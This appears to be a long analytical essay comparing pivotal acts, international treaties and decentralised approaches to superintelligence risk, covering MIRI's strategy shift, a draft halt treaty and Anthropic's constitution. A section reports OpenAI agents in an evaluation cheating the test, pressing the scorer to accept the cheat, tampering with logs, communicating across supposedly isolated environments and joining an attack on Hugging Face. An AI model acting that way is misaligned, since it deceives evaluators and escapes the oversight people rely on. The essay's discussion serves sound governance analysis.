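Bensinger's main doubt about processes was that extra steps and participants make a plan harder to check and easier to delay. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause harm from one that is unlikely to be followed by harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked testing for the virus. This reduced the risk that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more damage. Similarly, a rule that slows a careful AI project might make that project less likely to cause a disaster but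 let a careless project build AGI first. In 2022, Bensinger favoured slowing the whole field, but he opposed slowing the most careful group once it was building AGI, because he expected careful groups to be well behind reckless ones already.

Bensinger argued that even people who put the chance that humanity will need a pivotal act at only 10 percent should want to keep the option open. Whether they should depends on how much harm keeping it open would do. Suppose preparations would save humanity in half of the cases where an act was needed, a gain of five percentage points. If they also caused a fatal race in more than about 5.6 percent of the other cases, they would do more harm than good (0.9 × 5.6 is about five). Critch argues in his first post that this harm is large, but he is writing about organisations that intend to act. Bensinger was mostly asking for the freedom to discuss pivotal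 acts openly, which would frighten competitors much less.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how AI will develop. A commenter who favoured gradual routes objected that the definition of a pivotal act excludes changes that work only in combination, such as a measure with an 80 percent chance of making another fifth of AI developers take safety seriously each year. The commenter thought the two sides differed because one generally expected smooth progress and the other expected jumps. Bensinger said he had no such general expectation. He thought AGI was an invention that would at some point start working, and that it would be useful for almost everything. He expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of a group learning how to build it, unless someone completed a pivotal act or process first. Each of them gave the other's preferred route only about a 2 to 5 percent chance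 of being the one that saves humanity.

So far, AI development has been more gradual than Bensinger expected, though not slow. Several companies have stayed close in capability, and their systems have shown dangerous abilities without ending the world. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing "drastically" fast since roughly the summer of 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. Gradual progress gives people warnings, but they also need time to respond to them.

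### When countries keep their promises

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each side's inspectors checked the other's work. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

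The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was much less effective at restraining its most important member, the Soviet Union. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. After signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

| Feature | Missile treaty | Biological weapons treaty | Limits on advanced AI |
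|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Inspectors could count large missiles and watch their destruction | None, and a weapons laboratory can resemble a vaccine laboratory | Inspectors could find large data centres, but copied software and better algorithms are much harder to detect |
| Number of actors | Two at signing | More than 180 countries today | A few leading companies, mostly in the United States and China, and perhaps many more later |
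| Value of defecting | Small, because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons | A weapon that others had given up | Possibly control of the world, or possibly death |

How reliable verification must be depends on how much a country could gain by defecting. Suppose a country would gain *G* by cheating successfully and lose *L* if caught, and inspectors have a probability *d* of catching it in time. On average, cheating is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which means *d* is less than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the loss, they have to catch more than 90 percent. A country that expected superintelligence to put it beyond punishment would fear no loss, so inspectors would deter it only if they could stop the project before it finished.

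But if a government believed that its own superintelligence would kill everyone, *G* would be negative and it would have no reason to cheat. Yudkowsky's forecast would therefore make an agreement easier if governments accepted it. They have reason to race only if they doubt the forecast or think they can control a system when others can't. If Critch's demonstrations provided convincing evidence of danger, governments would expect to gain less by cheating, and they could then rely on less perfect inspections.

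The number of actors is the feature most likely to get worse. If each party independently had a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, and one violation was enough to cause disaster, an agreement would hold about 90 percent of the time with two parties, 77 percent with five and 36 percent with twenty. Coordinating on AI is closer to the missile treaty case while only a few companies with huge data centres can build the most dangerous systems, but it will come to resemble the biological weapons treaty case if that ability spreads as Yudkowsky expects. Both views therefore imply that governments should reach an agreement early.

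### Whether a visible danger has brought in outsiders

Critch predicted that outsiders would help, and by December 2026 there was a real case to test this on. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises what he and two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own environment, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and METR's full report found that about 700 joined the attack.

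OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It resembled what Critch described, except that nobody had staged it. A surprising and alarming ability appeared before any AI could take over the world, and people outside the company could see it. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

An outside investigation by METR corrected the first account of the incident. The Decoder initially reported that the agents had wanted to steal the solutions to the test, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how it was scored. The investigation was small, with three investigators working on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to the report's opening as beSpacific (2026) reposted it. Investigators of an air crash can usually demand evidence by law, but these had only the access OpenAI agreed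 to give them. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, and ideally to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). This is good evidence for Critch, because a public body with real powers acted on a demonstrated danger within about four months. But a lawsuit over past conduct doesn't limit what other companies build. If California wins, OpenAI's rivals may become more careful to avoid similar claims, but developers in China will have little reason to change anything.

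A week later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The proposal has the scope that Critch's process needs. But Guterres can't bind any country to it, and missing a deadline set in a speech would draw much less attention than missing one set in a treaty.

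The agreement that governments and companies signed that month was far weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, joined ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. Shared alerts would help outsiders learn about dangers, which Critch's process requires, but an agreement that leaves out both leading AI powers can't stop a race between them.

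In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies went further and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field. They support the kind of coordination Critch wanted, but they also confirm that the means to carry it out did not exist four years after his posts.

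### How much time a company can buy

Anthropic has gone further than a statement by delaying its own training. In a second essay, published on November 30 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), Amodei said that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

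The delay shows that a leading company can give up some time while its competitors continue, which a strict version of the argument from competition would rule out. It is weaker evidence for Critch's prediction, because Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it, and the decision came from inside the industry. Amodei's September essay suggests that the speed of recent progress helped change his mind. That progress was a kind of demonstration, but Amodei was already worried before it persuaded him.

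The delay probably gains the world very little time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress speeds up, so it is uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 for the delay to gain a year.

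Companies would do more by waiting after each new model before using it for AI research. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei proposes that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by about 126. The effect is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour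 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) changed the lower speed in his comparison to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

Voluntary waiting could still lead to rules that apply to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's principles for legislation include outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He also reports that OpenAI wants to pace development. Such a law will be easier for Congress to pass if the leading American companies support it.

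But an American law would not cover China. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the United States could slow down alone for about that long before losing its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland shares some of this concern. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

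### What would count for each side

The first half of Critch's prediction has held up. AI showed alarming abilities before it could destroy the world, and investigators, a state government and the head of the United Nations responded. The second half, that outsiders would then put effective limits on every dangerous project, had not come true by early December 2026. But five months is a short time for international politics. Yudkowsky's period of three months to two years starts only when somebody has an AI able to destroy the world. The break-in came before that, so governments may have longer than this period to act.

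Guterres's deadline gives Critch's side a date to aim for. If the United States and China accepted inspections of large training runs by November 2027, and inspectors then stopped a run that broke the limits, that would be strong evidence that a pivotal process can work. A more modest success would be a law, passed in response to an incident, that made every American developer wait before using a new model for AI research, including those that did not join the Paris Call. A treaty without inspections would be weak evidence, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections.

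Yudkowsky's side would have a stronger case if an incident worse than the one at Hugging Face again led only to lawsuits and voluntary promises. Its case would be stronger still if a small group matched the leading systems using too little computing power for inspectors to notice, because coordination among the major powers would then fail even if they all kept their word. Neither event would show that a pivotal act could succeed.

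A year without major AI incidents would do very little to resolve the disagreement between Critch and Yudkowsky. Critch could credit better precautions, and the result would also fit Yudkowsky's view, since he expects the most dangerous faults to stay hidden until systems are more capable.

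## How far safety researchers and AI companies have moved away from these plans

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all argued for pivotal acts while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Since 2023, the institute has prioritized persuading governments to halt the development of superintelligence by international agreement. Others have moved less far. Anthropic tells its AI to refuse to help anyone take power illegitimately, but its chief executive still wants democracies to stay ahead of China. Adelstein published his case for handing power to AIs in 2026, after MIRI changed course.

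### MIRI's change of strategy

Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent being would be more moral. If that were true, a benevolent AI ruler would be easy to come by. Yudkowsky later decided that the assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, as MIRI recounts in its 2024 strategy update.

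For most of the next two decades it put its main hope in a technical solution. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good future to the events that would most likely have led to it:

1. Humanity works out what kind of long-run future it wants, without having to hurry.
2. It can do so because the world is stable and nobody is about to destroy it.
3. The world is stable because somebody has used a powerful new technology to end the "acute risk period".
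4. That project developed the technology with an aligned AGI that had only the abilities the job required.
5. The project had a big enough lead over its rivals to spend a long time on safety.

A suitable project would need strict secrecy, trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, enough money and a heavy emphasis on alignment. MIRI didn't believe any existing project qualified. The project could have been a small startup or a large multinational collaboration, but the requirements didn't include a mandate from a government or the public. MIRI's own role was research that might help developers choose designs they could understand.

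The sequence depended on somebody aligning an AGI in time. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed", and the institute spent the next two years looking for alternatives. In 2023, under a new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it from reckless actors. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

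Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had gained some hope of persuading people. GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Meanwhile, politicians and the public were taking warnings of extinction more seriously. At a US Senate forum Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of.

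Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the update. She argued for keeping a substantial focus on research, and expected influencing laboratories and building scientific agreement to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

In the new strategy, the public is mostly a source of pressure on politicians. In its communications plan, MIRI (2024) aims first at policymakers and their advisers, and wants to reach voters because elected politicians like to please them. It fears that the usual political process would reduce its proposals to ineffective compromises, though a democrat might say that compromise is how people who disagree share power. The plan does break with the secrecy of the 2017 scenario, since MIRI decided to say bluntly what it believes, even if it loses invitations and influence as a result.

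MIRI hasn't given up on superintelligence and says never building it would be tragic. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make humans smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to the smarter humans.

### The draft agreement

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Two months later, four of their colleagues drafted a treaty to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main terms:

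| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations; runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Models that already exist | No further training run above 10^23 operations |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility |
| Research | Limits or bans on work that makes general AI cheaper to train or AI chips more efficient; medical and other specialised uses remain free |
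| Inspections | Up to 20 a year in each country on suspicion of cheating, with access within 24 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and asylum |
| Withdrawal | Twelve months' notice, and the removal or destruction of all large chip clusters |

The cap on training was below the amount of computation developers were already using. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and those who owned only a few chips would not be monitored because they could do little harm. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run at full speed for two years to reach 10^24 operations.

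Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a cap on computing power would soon fail without it. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, so its developer wouldn't have to report it.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. The council could amend the treaty for everybody, while other countries could only suggest amendments. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who has power over AI today, and they would allow the council to grow.

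The plan also relies on force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, any member state may take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on computing facilities, even against a country that never signed. The draft allows force only as a last resort, forbids annexing territory, and requires the attacker to state publicly what it is doing and when it will stop. The attacker wouldn't need permission beforehand, though. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

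The agreement would therefore achieve the main aim of a pivotal act, which is to stop every dangerous AI project in the world. But governments would do this under published rules, and nobody would have to align an AGI first. The agreement would also take far longer than an emergency intervention. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades and would have to cover every country. By their estimate, if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

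They accept that governments aren't willing to sign anything like this yet. They describe one possible path towards it through smaller steps, starting with joint declarations and early work on verification, followed by secure lines between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs.

### Public consent as a condition

A month before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, launched the much shorter Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on October 22. The signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and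 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put their number at more than 50,000.

Under the second condition, the public could refuse to have a superintelligence built even if every scientist agreed that it would be safe. MIRI's 2017 scenario gave the public no such power. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, said the public should have a much stronger say.

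But the statement doesn't define buy-in, say which countries' publics count, or say who decides whether the condition has been met. A government might cite a favourable opinion poll as proof that it had met the condition, and polls on this subject are easy to read too much into. In an American poll the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because some of the other 95 percent may have been undecided or may have wanted only light rules.

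Supporters also differ in how much weight they give to the public. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the second condition. Scher and colleagues quote both conditions and present their agreement as one form such a ban could take. Before the halt ends, they suggest, there should be years of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work, controls on misuse and a globally monitored project. They add that world leaders may want to deal with problems such as unemployment and concentrated power first, but they don't mention public approval.

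### What Anthropic tells its AI about power

Soldiers can hold back from helping a leader seize power, as some did in South Korea in 2024, but an obedient AI would not. Anthropic has tried to address this in the "constitution" it published in January 2026, a long document that describes the values it wants its AI model Claude to have and that it uses in training. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters and tells it to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) adds that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

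A laboratory's AI that had absorbed this rule might refuse if staff ordered it to disable every rival's computers. But that would depend on what the AI considered illegitimate. If it was convinced that a rival's system was about to kill everyone, it might consider the attack a legitimate way to save people.

Critics object that Anthropic keeps control of Claude's constitution. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, point out that in conflicts over safety the constitution gives the final say to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes". No outside body decides whether those processes are legitimate, and the company writes, interprets and revises the document. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* finds that the constitution includes little about how anyone could hold Anthropic to account.

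The constitution also doesn't cover every version of Claude. Anthropic told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the department then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Abiri observes that Anthropic was defending limits in its contract and that the constitution played no part in the dispute. The military later used Claude in its strikes on Iran, including to help identify targets. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but thinks such questions shouldn't depend on one chief executive's courage.

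Anthropic has had evidence since 2023 that the public would write somewhat different rules for an AI. That year, it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half and put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on them showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's principles, and did as well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution doesn't mention the experiment.

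OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. The promise covers the company's own conduct, whereas Anthropic's rule requires the model to disobey the company. Google DeepMind has no team devoted to its models' character, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, though it could still have rules about power.

Companies can also withdraw such promises. Klaassen and Schroeder report that Anthropic made what it presented as a binding commitment to stop developing models that could help create weapons of mass destruction or improve themselves excessively, even if stopping meant falling behind its rivals. They report that Anthropic has since retreated from that commitment.

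### Strategies that still seek a lead

Whether people want to win the race to superintelligence or end it depends a good deal on whether they think anyone can control one. Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines agree that a superintelligence may arrive within years and could overpower any opponent. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect its makers to control it, which gives them a reason to build it first, while believers in the extinction doctrine don't, and so have a reason to stop everyone from building it. Amadori and colleagues describe a third, "replacement doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance or causing extinction, and so have little reason to want either a decisive lead or a worldwide halt. Amadori and colleagues were classifying forecasts rather than policies, so none of the three doctrines calls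 for cooperation.

Two well-known essays from 2024 argued that democracies should take the lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead. He hoped they could keep it and bring about an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies hold on to the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win the AI race. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

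This would be a kind of cooperation, but China would agree to it because it had lost. Both essays also assume that the winning side would remain democratic. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overrides the government. An engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system might be able to stage one. Harlan (2024) reports in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* that Bensinger replied to Aschenbrenner that the United States should lead an international alliance to halt progress towards superintelligence instead of racing to build it.

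Amodei has since changed his emphasis. In 2026 he delayed Anthropic's next model and urged the industry to slow down, but he still opposes a pause. A forecast that once encouraged racing also looks doubtful. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. By late 2026, Amodei said American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

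MacAskill wants to spread power more widely. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he said that many people who worry about existential risk favour intense concentration of power, because a single strong actor might guide humanity through a dangerous period. He rejects this view, though he doesn't think it is insane. He expects any single actor to have mistaken moral views, and points out that people who have gained total power include Stalin, Hitler and Mao. Someone with no equals would also hear few objections, and so have less reason to reconsider.

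If governments are going to build superintelligence, MacAskill would prefer a coalition of democracies to the United States alone. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian during this period, but that five are unlikely all to do so. If each of the five had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that all of them turned authoritarian would be 0.03 percent, but the chance that at least one did would be 67 percent. The coalition would therefore have to withstand an authoritarian member. MacAskill expects the members to instruct their AI not to help anyone carry out a coup, because none of them would want one in another member state. But the risks may not be independent, since a technology that makes coups easier in one country would probably make them easier in the others.

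Wiblin told MacAskill that some readers had found Forethought's version of an international project dystopian, because the coalition would have to get rid of its competitors to keep its lead. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension". He said he had been trying to design the best version of such a project in case there is one, and that the likely alternative was an American project, which worried him more.

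The idea of a pivotal act also survives, partly because a new method that needed little computing power could still let one project get far ahead of the others. Burning every advanced chip would achieve little unless somebody also stopped people from making more, perhaps forever. One recent variant tries to avoid this coercion. An aligned AI on the verge of rapidly improving itself would demonstrate its power, explain the danger, harm nobody and switch itself off, so that people could decide for themselves whether to regulate AI. But a laboratory would first have to build an aligned AI that powerful, which MIRI no longer expects anyone to manage in time.

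### Why they changed course

MIRI says it changed its strategy because it lost confidence in alignment research and saw a political opening. Both reasons concern what is likely to work, and MIRI does not list Critch's warning about how planning a pivotal act affects an organisation. A change made for these reasons could be reversed. If someone found a reliable way to align an AGI and governments lost interest in a treaty, the same reasoning might lead MIRI back to a single project with a long lead. Bourgon's update says the institute should drop any strategy that turns out to be wrong.

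Fear of human power grabs explains more of what Anthropic and MacAskill say. It is a secondary reason for Scher and colleagues, who write that misalignment is the main motive for a halt but also argue that, on the current path, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. This fear overlaps with the democratic objections but differs from them. Someone who fears only a tyrant could accept a benevolent guardian AI that no human could capture, and MacAskill's case for spreading power rests largely on the better decisions he expects it to produce.

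The clearest democratic argument is in the Statement on Superintelligence and in Aguirre and Bengio's comments on it. It resembles Lazar and Pascal's 2023 argument that democracies should decide whether they want AGI at all. But people can conclude that the public deserves a say without reading democratic theory, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Scher and colleagues' 87 references include nothing by Dahl, Estlund, Landemore, or Cremer and Kemp.

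The one documented link between the critics and the campaign is the economist Daron Acemoglu, who co-wrote *How AI Fails Us* and signed the statement. His signature shows that a critic of centralised AI development joined safety researchers in asking for a ban, but not that his criticism had changed their minds.

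## Whether treaties and decentralised control meet the same objections

A treaty against superintelligence would move the decision from laboratories to governments. But somebody would still need the power to stop every developer in the world, so some objections to a decisive actor also apply to the treaty. Proposals to spread AI widely or to let citizens decide what companies may build raise the same questions about who authorises the arrangement, who can contest it afterwards, and what new power it creates.

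### The power behind an enforced halt

A halt works only if it covers every country. Scher and colleagues' draft would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition, which they expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. If a state refused, the coalition could impose sanctions and visa bans, keep AI chips out of the country and, as a last resort, disrupt dangerous projects. To find existing chips, intelligence agencies and police would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity-use data and whistleblower tips. Inspectors would also interview researchers to check that nobody was doing banned work.

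This coalition would share one important feature with a singleton, the ability to defeat every challenge, though only in the development of superintelligence. It would need that ability because the halt would fail if any state could build a superintelligence in defiance of it. It would not need to set taxes or allocate territory, and its two leading members would remain rivals, each free to leave. The preventive policing that Bostrom considered would reach much further into people's lives.

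A narrow task can grow, though. Agencies that track chips and electricity use could also find the servers of an opposition newspaper. Scher and colleagues expect that the research restrictions would begin with certain kinds of machine learning and may eventually have to cover more. They concede that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present race creates more. That is plausible if the race would end with one company or state in control of a superintelligence, but they do not measure either risk.

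The halt has a large advantage over a guardian AI, because people would run it. Officials can be secretive or corrupt, but journalists, judges and rival governments can understand what they are doing, so Rost's worry about a ruler whose reasoning nobody can follow doesn't apply. Member states could also take their power back, which makes the arrangement a delegation in Dahl's sense. A later generation that disagreed with the halt could lift it, although that would be too late for people who had died of diseases that better AI might have cured.

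### What ratification adds

A state that ratifies a treaty publicly consents to its limits. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. The government must present its case, opponents can campaign against it, and a later government can withdraw. If a laboratory disables its rivals' computers, the rivals get no public case beforehand, no vote, and no chance to oppose the decision or withdraw later.

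A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that agree to it. If the United States and China ratified a halt, they would gain no authority over Brazil. The UN Security Council could impose obligations on all UN members, but Russia, France or Britain could veto the resolution, and most countries have no seat on the Council. For a country that refuses to sign, an enforced halt therefore looks much like a pivotal act, since a stronger power stops its project without its consent. Enforcement would have to be justified by the danger the project poses to everyone else, which depends on the evidence, not on how many states have signed. The treaty would at least restrict its most powerful members too, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons.

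Where governments don't answer to their people, ratification also shows what the rulers want but is little evidence of what the people want. In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar wrote that just over a quarter of humanity lived in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016. Americans could vote out one of the two governments that would at first run the draft treaty, but the other 96 percent of the world's population could vote out neither.

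A Chinese farmer would still benefit from a halt that prevented extinction, and it would forbid her only something she could never do anyway. It therefore needs much less justification than a ruler who decides how she lives. But it could also endanger her by giving her government a respectable reason to monitor computers, and she couldn't challenge that monitoring in an independent court. The treaty could require governments to use inspection data only to verify the halt, and let individuals complain to an international court, as Europeans can about human rights violations. Governments that dislike scrutiny would probably resist such terms. Since a halt without China would fail, negotiators might have to give up protections for Chinese citizens to get their government's signature.

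### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would avoid most of these powers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of it. They consider a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI the most speculative of the risks they discuss, partly because people wouldn't trust a system with major tasks until it had proved reliable in minor ones.

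They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples are export controls, licences, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such policies concentrate the market in a few companies. Many products then depend on the same model and share its flaws, just as the many computers running Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let worms spread. Only those companies' own researchers have the deep access that safety research needs. And because training keeps getting cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working.

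Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to deal with harm. They would protect the free press, build early-warning systems, shield whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. These measures should help however AI develops. They also favour open models and competition among regulators, but admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. Policymakers should therefore pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

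They also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is close to Estlund's requirement that political power be acceptable to all qualified points of view. They argue that estimates of the risk from AI come from neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so a government that relied on them to ban a system would be imposing one group's guesses on everyone else.

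But allowing developers to build superintelligence also imposes a risk on other people. Someone who thinks it might kill her can reasonably object to running that risk for the sake of a developer's freedom. Even if the chance of extinction were only 0.1 percent, the expected toll would be eight million deaths. Since reasonable people can reject both a ban and unrestricted development, the principle can't settle the matter by itself. It does give governments a reason to publish their evidence and to choose the mildest restriction that would work.

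Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists three marks of an extraordinary measure: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A unilateral pivotal act has all three. A ratified halt would also restrict people before any harm has occurred and burden many harmless researchers, but it would go through normal lawmaking unless a member state attacked someone's computers on its own initiative.

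They also doubt that nuclear arms control is a good precedent. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, its main techniques are well known, and rivals can catch up within months. They fear that controls would grow until every model needed government approval and researchers faced travel restrictions. The United States once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They add that a society that relied on restrictions could be badly unprepared if a breakthrough suddenly made powerful models cheap to train.

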